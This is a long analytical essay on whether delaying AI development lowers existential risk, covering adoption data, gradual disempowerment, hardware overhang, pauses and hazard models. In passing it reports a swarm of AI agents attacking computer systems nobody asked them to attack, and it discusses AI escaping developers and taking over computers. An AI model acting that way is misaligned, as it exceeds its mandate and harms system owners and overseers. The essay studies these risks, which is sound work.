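In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect developers to build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, but they accepted that if this happened, things "would not be normal at all".

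Both sides recognise that the protection from slow spread applies to AI that still depends on people to fill its gaps, and that it may fail for the AI that most worries people who fear takeover. The AI 2027 camp added that the protection might weaken somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

All five also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Slow spread is useful because it gives outsiders time to adapt, which they cannot do if they do not know a system exists. The statement therefore asks companies to quickly share information about capabilities and safety incidents with the public. It also treats the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks.

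### How fast AI was spreading in 2026

The figures for 2026 partly support both sides, because they measure different things. Individuals have adopted AI quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of people in the United States reported using it in May 2026.

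Firms have moved more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business, based on a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. These firms employed a larger share of workers, 32%, because large firms adopt sooner. Even among adopters, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Adoption was much higher, at 50–60%, among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

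The firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. At that pace, 90% of them would use AI after about nine years, which suggests that the adoption stage could take roughly a decade. This estimate is crude because adoption often speeds up and then levels off, rather than rising in a straight line. Reorganising a firm around AI takes longer than first using it, so "decades" remains a plausible forecast for diffusion, though three years of data are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

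AI developers use AI far more heavily than most firms do. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Writing code is not the same as doing research, and people still chose what to build. But a company can depend heavily on AI for its main work while four fifths of American firms do not use AI at all. Slow adoption by other firms is therefore very weak evidence about the danger inside AI developers.

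The 2026 figures are therefore mildly reassuring about harms that require the whole economy to rely on AI, because most firms still have time to learn from the early adopters. But the national average is the wrong figure for judging harms that start inside an AI developer.

### Gradual disempowerment

Even where AI spreads slowly, that may not be enough to protect people. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

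*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how slow change could end in a permanent loss of human control, even without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots against people. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can also vote or take their money elsewhere, but those controls work better when institutions depend on people. As AI replaces human work and judgment, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

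Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with AI because the AI makes fewer bad loans. Rival banks follow to keep their costs down. As other industries do the same, the government collects less tax from wages and more from the companies that own AI, so it listens to those companies more. Officials use AI to draft rules, and legislators use AI to read them because the rules have become too long for people. AI also writes much of the news voters read about these changes. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but after several decades people may have little influence over any of these institutions. Governments funded by oil revenue are a rough precedent, since many need their citizens' taxes less and listen to their citizens less.

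Slow spread helped in the hospital example because early mistakes warned later users. The bank's AI works well, so there are no such warnings. The harm builds up from many successful replacements, none of which looks like an accident worth investigating. A manager who sees the problem still has a reason to go ahead, since refusing would cost the bank money and hardly change the overall outcome.

People's ability to correct course may also shrink during the delay. Suppose human influence over major institutions starts at 100 on some scale and falls by 3% a year, and people can no longer reverse the decline once it drops below 50. They have about 23 years to act. If AI spreads half as fast and influence falls by 1.5% a year, they have about 46 years. If nobody acts in that time, the slower pace only postpones the loss.

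The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured such a decline. The strongest reason to doubt it is that companies and governments may continue to need people, which could stall the process. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and in the Asterisk statement they predict that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. People could also use AI to strengthen their position, for example to check what officials are doing or to understand a long bill. That would require AI that faithfully serves ordinary users, and enough people who use it this way.

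A society benefits from a slow decline only if it notices in time and can still act. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence in the economy, culture and politics, limiting AI's role in important decisions and giving people better ways to make their wishes count. A government could, for instance, track how much of its revenue comes from wages and how many of its decisions an official could explain without AI. It would help to agree in advance what level would trigger action, because each year's change would be easy to excuse. Banks would also have to keep some staff who can assess loans themselves, so that they could return to human lending decisions. The limits would have to apply to all competing banks, since a bank that returned to human loan officers on its own would lose business to the others.

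## How the cause of a delay changes the risk that follows

Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the delay came from one missing idea, researchers will find it when they have far more computing power than they had in 2030. If they had the ideas but lacked the chips, the first AGI will probably use as much computing power as its developers can afford. AI could go from human level to far beyond it much faster in the first case, because there would be computing power to spare.

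| Cause of the delay | What stops | What keeps growing | When the block ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ideas | Progress towards AGI | Chips, data centres and budgets | One discovery can use all of them at once |
| Too few chips, too little power or money | Growth in training and experiments | Algorithms, though more slowly | Progress usually recovers as supply does |
| Limits on training | The largest training runs | Chips, algorithms and rivals outside the rules | AI jumps ahead if the limits end suddenly and developers can catch up |
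| Limits on release | Public use of new models | Models inside the companies | The public meets several improvements at once |

### When the missing piece is an idea

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. That hardware may already be in use for something else. For example, data centres that run chatbots could switch to running AGI soon after a company built it.

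Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a popular argument that cheap computing power on the scale of the human brain would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Critics objected that fast hardware does not tell anyone how to write the software. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains what follows if the critics are right. ("Singularity" here means an intelligence explosion.)

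If hardware is the last thing missing, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they have just enough computing power to run it. They will have little to spare for extra copies, so the growth of hardware will limit how fast AI advances from there. If software is the last thing missing, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime. Developers can then run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions, and set them to work on improving AI.

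Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and the crucial idea comes ten years late. That is four doublings, so the same money buys 16 times as much computing power. A company that could have run 1,000 copies of the first AGI can now run 16,000, or more if its budget has grown.

Sandberg concludes that it is hard to "coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". Many people who expect AGI to be late think that current methods lack something essential. If Sandberg is right, these people should be the most worried about a sudden takeoff, which makes a late arrival less reassuring.

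The argument is weaker if the missing piece is a series of small ideas. Companies would apply each idea to their existing hardware as they found it, and AI would improve in steps. But progress in other technologies has sometimes depended on several ideas at once. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that most new generations of fibre-optic cable needed one significant design change, but one generation needed three together. That generation came late, and performance then rose rapidly back to the old trend.

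### When chips, power or money run short

In 2010 Sandberg pointed out that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent. Since 2020, increases in computing power have driven much of AI's progress, so a shortage of chips is now a more plausible cause of delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth in computing power will slow because the next steps would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, with uncertain returns, and because larger projects take longer to build.

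A chip shortage also slows the search for ideas, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that better software alone cannot set off runaway progress.

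If a shortage of computing power delays AI and lasts into takeoff, it slows takeoff too. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that takeoff would take about six times as long if an AI company had a tenth of the computing power for research and training, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps the models it has already trained and continues to find better algorithms.

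A chip shortage is a safer cause of delay than a missing idea because it adds time during takeoff, when researchers can study the most relevant systems. It also leaves a smaller overhang of unused improvements, since companies use each better algorithm on the chips they have. New factories and power stations take years to build, so chip supply will probably recover gradually. AI could still jump ahead if the shortage led researchers to an efficient method that worked even better at large scale, and chips then suddenly became plentiful.

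### Limits on training and on release

Governments could also cap the computing power that developers use to train a model. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that such a cap leads to rapid progress later only if the cap suddenly ends or developers evade it, and developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it.

Suppose the largest training run would normally grow fourfold each year, and a law freezes its size for three years. If developers can catch up completely, the first run after the freeze is 64 times as large as the last one before it. If they cannot catch up at all, growth resumes at fourfold a year and AI stays three years behind its old path.

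AI Impacts expects an outcome somewhere in between. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, so they would probably waste some of the computing power if they skipped several sizes. During the freeze they would also miss out on the revenue, investment and skilled staff that better models attract.

A cap that rises gradually avoids most of this problem. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, favours caps that governments can raise faster or slower as they learn more. Nobody knows in advance when safety work will be most valuable, and a complete pause that starts too early might leave no time for that work later.

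Limits on release do much less to slow AI down. A company that is allowed to train a model but not sell it can still learn from the training and use the model to build the next one. Such limits therefore give little protection against a system that escapes from its developer. They could even be harmful if people outside the company then get several generations of improvement in one product, without having had a chance to adapt.

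A release limit can still reduce misuse while a company improves its safeguards. AI Impacts notes that sharing a new model with researchers could provide much of its safety benefit without a public launch. Preparing the rest of society is harder, although alarming demonstrations might help.

### Sam Altman's case for an early start

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that AGI might be safer if it came soon. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reprints the passage, in which he considers four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff and says many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest. He expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier and to slow takeoff by leaving less overhang, or unused computing power. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn from real systems and society time to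 adapt.

Altman's case for early arrival depends on trading time before takeoff for a slower takeoff, not on early arrival being safer in itself. If takeoff were equally slow either way, a later start would give people more time before it and the same time during it. If moving faster now brought AGI forward by a year but made takeoff six months longer, a month during takeoff would have to be worth two months beforehand for the trade to break even. That ratio is plausible for safety research, and the trade would be worthwhile under Bostrom's assumed rates of progress before and after AGI exists.

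It is much less clear that going faster now gains that much time later. A commenter on Altman's essay pointed out that in 2023 developers were still far from using all the computing power they could have bought, so very early AGI would have had a large overhang too. Developers also lose revenue and staff during a training freeze, so not all the resources left unused during a pause remain available afterwards.

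AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for examples of overhang, where something external, such as a war or a law, halted a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. It found no good examples.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after an interruption. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. In between, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a record-breaking car, speeds rose very quickly for two years, but did not quite get back to the trend.

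AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Investors and students also lose interest in a technology that might stay banned. And because AI companies are major customers for advanced chips, a halt to AI would slow chip development too.

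This is fairly good evidence that a jump is not the normal result of a legal pause. It is much less relevant to a delay caused by missing ideas, for which the fibre-optic cables are a better precedent. Also, none of the technologies in the search could do research on its own successor, so a small overhang might matter more for AI.

Altman's plans also fit poorly with his argument. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objected that he was trying to expand the world supply of AI chips, which would leave more computing power available for a fast takeoff. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy of the article, its author added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. The more chips a company has when its AI becomes able to do research, the more copies it can set to work. This holds even if, as Altman could reply, chips in constant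 use are not an overhang.

Altman preferred an early start to AI and a slow takeoff. AI has moved quickly towards the early start since 2023, but METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic puts the slow takeoff in doubt.

### Rivals who keep going

When only some developers slow down, the others catch up. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shows how quickly this could happen. He works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leader stops completely and a rival has a share $s$ of the leader's computing power, the rival draws level after

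$$T = 8 \log_2(1/s) \text{ months}.$$

During a pause, a rival with 10% of the leader's computing power needs about 27 months to catch up, and one with 1% needs about 53. These times are uncertain because estimates of how long the required computing power takes to halve range from five to 14 months. Research might slow during a pause because fewer people would publish ideas and run large experiments, or it might speed up as AI does more of the work.

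A developer can therefore slow down safely only within its lead, unless its rivals slow down too. Suppose a careful company has a six-month lead. If it spends four months on safety, it still finishes first, with a safer system. If it spends a year, a less careful rival may finish first, and the delay could increase the conditional risk. The company might still drop out, for instance because it refuses to build something so dangerous, but somebody else would probably build it.

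Carlsmith argues that the incentives to race are not always as bad as people assume. He imagines two countries that each see a 50% chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If its rival is racing, each country has a reason to race too. If its rival is going slowly, racing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, which winning may not justify. So both racing and both going slowly can be stable, and which one happens depends largely on what each country expects the other to do. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

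### Amodei's two essays

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over computers across the internet.

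Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

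He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Amodei said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely.

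Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

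Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) posted his statement on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

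### Why six weeks can become two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much these measures would delay powerful AI. In his group's model, the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Waiting periods have a larger effect if companies keep them up throughout takeoff:

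| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the figures are medians of wide distributions.

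The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can still improve algorithms, run experiments and train existing models further, and when pretraining starts in January it can use whatever they have learned. Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster. If it arrives six weeks late, the company loses 5% of 42 days' work, or about two days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would lose the company three weeks of work at the new speed.

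A waiting period directly slows the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If one model is put to work late, its successor is finished late and is then subject to the same wait, so the delays can add up. White-collar work is automated after more rounds of improvement than AI research is, which probably helps explain why its automation is delayed longer.

The change in arrival date doesn't fully measure the value of a delay. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the model, even if that work delayed AGI by only two days.

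Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

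In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that good practice and moderate caution are enough. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes what a much longer delay might involve. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's creators, said in Axios' *First look* that the development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

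Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to develop. From the early 2030s, they would allow more capable AI by raising a shared limit at the same rate in both countries.

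In the scenario, the governments pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The governments let AI advance further only when it is reliably aligned, which happens around 2040.

Life would still change very quickly. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

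The delay is limited to about a decade partly because several threats to the agreement grow with time. Arms control treaties often collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by the blogger's count. Either country could secretly train a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, though the AI Futures Project thinks the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. By Carlsmith's formula, a project with 1.5% of the computing power would match a frozen leader in about four years, but matching the leader is easier than gaining a decisive advantage, and Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic research. Eventually, better chips and algorithms could make it possible to train dangerous AI on a computer no larger than one a university might own, and inspectors could no longer find every project.

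Critics on LessWrong worry most about algorithms. One argued that researchers who are still allowed to share their ideas will probably discover a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another pointed out that Plan A lets computing power grow while holding algorithms back, so a breakthrough could be run on more hardware. A safety agreement would then have created the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described. A contributor to the scenario favours a variant called Plan A*, which would severely restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. The contributor thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

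### The case against slowing down

A stricter proposal, known as Plan S, would stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the plan. The paper concedes that the agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak sensitive information, but it argues that racing to superintelligence is riskier.

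Carlsmith supports slowing down when safety requires it, but his main worry is that it could concentrate power. The easiest way to enforce a global limit might be to put all advanced AI in one project, or to let one country become strong enough to police the rest. Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, but a secret research team with a few hidden chips is much harder to find. Watching researchers everywhere would take surveillance that he calls extremely scary in itself.

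He also takes seriously the danger that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states, which might then use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent global tyranny as well as extinction, so a delay that made AI easier to align could still increase the overall risk. Someone who thinks only human extinction matters may dismiss this danger.

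If the delay came from an international agreement to pause AI development, restarting could be as hard as stopping. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods, approve its next model and keep the secrets from competitors. An international regulator would need staff from rival countries, and each government would expect the others' staff to pass its secrets home. If governments withheld the necessary evidence, they might have no trusted way to show that the next system was safe, and the agreement could break down before anyone had made good use of the delay.

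Carlsmith doubts that countries could sustain a pause for several decades, mainly because algorithmic research is hard to restrict. He thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those first years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

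## Other dangers during the wait

Even if a delay makes AI safer, something else, such as an engineered pandemic, could end civilisation during the wait. Delay lowers total risk only if each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by more than that year's risk from other causes.

### When waiting stops paying

Binder put this trade-off into a simple model in 2021, which Bostrom credits in his own work on timing. Write $h$ for the background hazard, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from anything other than superintelligence. Write $r$ for the risk that superintelligence causes one if somebody launches it now, and $s$ for the proportional rate at which safety work cuts that risk each year. Assume that a safe superintelligence ends all the other dangers. If people wait $T$ years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

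$$S(T) = e^{-hT}\,(1 - r(T)), \qquad r(T) = r_0 e^{-sT}.$$

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting slightly longer shrinks the first factor at a proportional rate of $h$ and raises the second at a rate of $s\,r/(1-r)$. Waiting therefore helps while

$$s\,\frac{r}{1-r} > h,$$

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at $r^* = h/(h+s)$. Reaching that level takes $\frac{1}{s}\ln(r_0/r^*)$ years. If AI risk starts at 30% and falls by 5% of its remaining value each year, the results are:

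| Background hazard per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Survival with the best wait | Survival after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 55 years | 2% | 93% | 81% |
| 1% | About 12 years | 17% | 74% | 74% |
| 3% | None | 30% | 70% | 61% |

Launching at once gives a 70% chance of survival in every row. The ten-year delay cuts AI risk to about 18% in every row, but in the last row it raises total risk from 30% to 39%. With these inputs, the delay lowers total risk only if the background hazard is below about 1.6% a year.

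All three inputs are guesses. The 30% is only an illustration, and the 5% is the slower of the two rates that Bostrom assumed for the years before AGI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same condition to an AI company that divides its computing power between safety and other work, and notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

The best wait depends heavily on the unknown rate of safety progress. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the best wait is 34 years if safety work cuts AI risk by 10% a year, and 119 years if the cut is 1% a year. If the cut is less than about 0.23% a year, the best wait is zero. Slower progress lengthens the best wait because each gain takes longer, until progress is too slow to justify waiting.

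A mistake about the background hazard can be just as harmful. If people wait 55 years because they think the hazard is 0.1% a year when it is really 1%, their chance of survival is 57%, lower than if they had launched immediately.

The model implies that if the background hazard never falls, humanity should eventually launch AI no matter how dangerous it is, because something else is certain to destroy humanity in the end. But people can also lower the hazard directly, through measures such as arms control or better defences against pandemics. In the table, cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.1% raises the best achievable chance of survival from 74% to 93%. It also makes the risk of a long wait for safer AI acceptable.

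The relevant hazard also depends on whose survival the decision-maker cares about. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch once AI risk fell to 17%, even if humanity faced a yearly hazard of only 0.1% and would do better to wait until the risk fell to 2%. Binder noticed that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut AI risk from 25% to 15%, the government might launch at once. This would leave humanity worse off only if something else, such as a treaty, would have kept the government waiting until the risk fell below 15%.

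Bostrom's preference for speed similarly comes from the death rate during the wait. At the 2.5% yearly death rate in his model, launching immediately is the best choice in the example with a 30% starting risk and 5% yearly progress.

### How large the other dangers are

Ord's *The Precipice* gives estimates for many of these dangers, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, by McAleese, sets them beside the risk from AI. They are chances of existential catastrophe over a century:

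| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks, including asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

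Ord's estimates for the dangers other than AI add up to almost 9% over the century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.09% a year, close to the first row of the earlier table. By contrast, a hazard of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century, and 3% a year would mean 95%. Someone who accepts Ord's figures and a 30% starting risk from AI should welcome a ten-year delay, unless safety work makes hardly any progress.

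These numbers are also judgments. Nearly all of the total comes from the three categories that depend on future technology, and one of those covers dangers nobody has yet identified.

Ord's 10% already allows for future safety work, so McAleese starts higher, putting the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at about 50%. McAleese picked this figure as a rough middle value between Ord's 10% and the 90% or more that might apply if nobody had worked on alignment. McAleese expected research to reduce the risk by one percentage point a year, so solving alignment would take about 50 years.

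The steady fall in risk is a guess that several effects cancel out. Progress slows because researchers solve the easier problems first, but the number of researchers grows, and their work becomes more relevant as AI comes to resemble the eventual superintelligence. If the risk instead fell each year by 2% of its remaining value, it would start falling at the same pace but still be 18% after 50 years.

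McAleese first compares that yearly gain of one point with the state risks, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. Together they add about 0.003 points of risk a year, roughly 300 times less. If they were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

The dangers from new technologies are far larger, at about 8% over the century, which is close to Ord's figure for AI. McAleese treats these as transition risks, so the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a method that lets small groups engineer pandemics will arrive in 2040 and carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2038 adds none of that risk, but delaying it further to 2042 adds all of it, because the method would then arrive before superintelligence could help.

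Building superintelligence first would let humanity face the other technologies with its help. But hurrying would leave fewer years for alignment research, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit. McAleese prefers Bostrom's idea of *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments slowed risky biotechnology as well as AI, AI safety researchers could have more time without humanity facing the dangers of biotechnology first.

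McAleese concludes that a delay tends to lower total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else, and to raise it otherwise. An extra year is probably still worthwhile because AI is probably the largest transition risk, but centuries of delay probably are not, since safety research would eventually remove less risk each year than other new technologies added.

A war that comes nowhere near ending humanity can also make AI more dangerous, because it could break up the cooperation that a safe transition needs and push governments to build AI recklessly. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would add ten percentage points to AI risk. Each year of waiting then adds about 0.1 points of expected risk. That is about 30 times the direct risk from all the state risks combined, but only a tenth of what McAleese assumes a year of research removes, so it would not overturn the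 case for a short delay.

### Faster growth and fewer dangerous years

Some economists argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer, even if each new technology is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the yearly hazard $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. Humanity has to pass through every level, and the total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

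$$X = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed of progress, and the chance of surviving is $e^{-X}$. If a dangerous stage of technology lasts 100 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe during it is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 4.9%. Faster progress may raise this year's hazard by bringing a more dangerous stage forward, but it still lowers the total hazard.

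This works only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Stopping progress does not help in this model, because it leaves humanity facing the same hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

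Policy is a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to give up more income for safety. The hazard may then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and falling later, as pollution has often done in industrialising countries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains how this supports faster growth in an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model. Faster growth can increase the danger each year but shorten the dangerous period, because society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner.

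In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping forward ten years in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points, because ten years at today's risk add up to only about a 1% chance of catastrophe. If ten more years of safety research would cut AI risk by several percentage points, waiting would easily be worth the added risk.

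Transition risk changes the result. Suppose the yearly hazard from developing new technology is proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time needed to cover a given stretch of technology, so the total risk of that stretch is proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta-1}$:

- If $\zeta = 1$, speed makes no difference. Each discovery is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and pulling faster does not change the odds per pull.
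- If $\zeta = 2$, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, because experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once.
- If $\zeta = 0.5$, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by about 30%.

Stopping altogether is the safest choice if all the risk comes from new discoveries.

A good policy response makes faster growth safe in more cases. With the simulation's values, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below 5 and society is already making sacrifices for safety. This result depends on one safety measure protecting against several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't meet this condition, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other plausible models would probably give less favourable results.

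They also assume that governments regulate well and that progress speeds up evenly across all technologies. In one of their counterexamples, safety measures improve as time passes, regardless of how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology then reduces the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero. This case resembles one in which AI advances faster than researchers can learn to control it.

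Carl Shulman made a related objection in the discussion of an early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Wealth alone need not make governments more careful, because a rich country may still spend heavily on dangerous weapons if it fears that a rival will conquer it. The same fear can drive a race to build superintelligence.

The December 2025 version of the paper, whose abstract the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published, still finds that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, treats this as a general case against slowing down and says that risk "is outrun". But it also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Any state risk keeps the safest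 growth rate above zero, but transition risk can still limit how high it is.

A positive growth rate for technology as a whole also does not determine how fast AI should advance. If AI is late while medicine, energy and biotechnology advance as before, the world has not stagnated. It goes without whatever protection AI would have provided, but it also postpones the danger from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves allow for safety measures that target a particular risk without slowing progress much elsewhere.

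### When AI makes the wait more dangerous

The background hazard has so far excluded AI, but AI well short of superintelligence could raise it. Bostrom says near-AGI systems could make waiting more dangerous through the spread of biological weapons, autonomous weapons, growing confusion about what is true, and tension between countries. In the earlier example, if such systems raised the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 1%, the best wait would fall from 55 years to 12.

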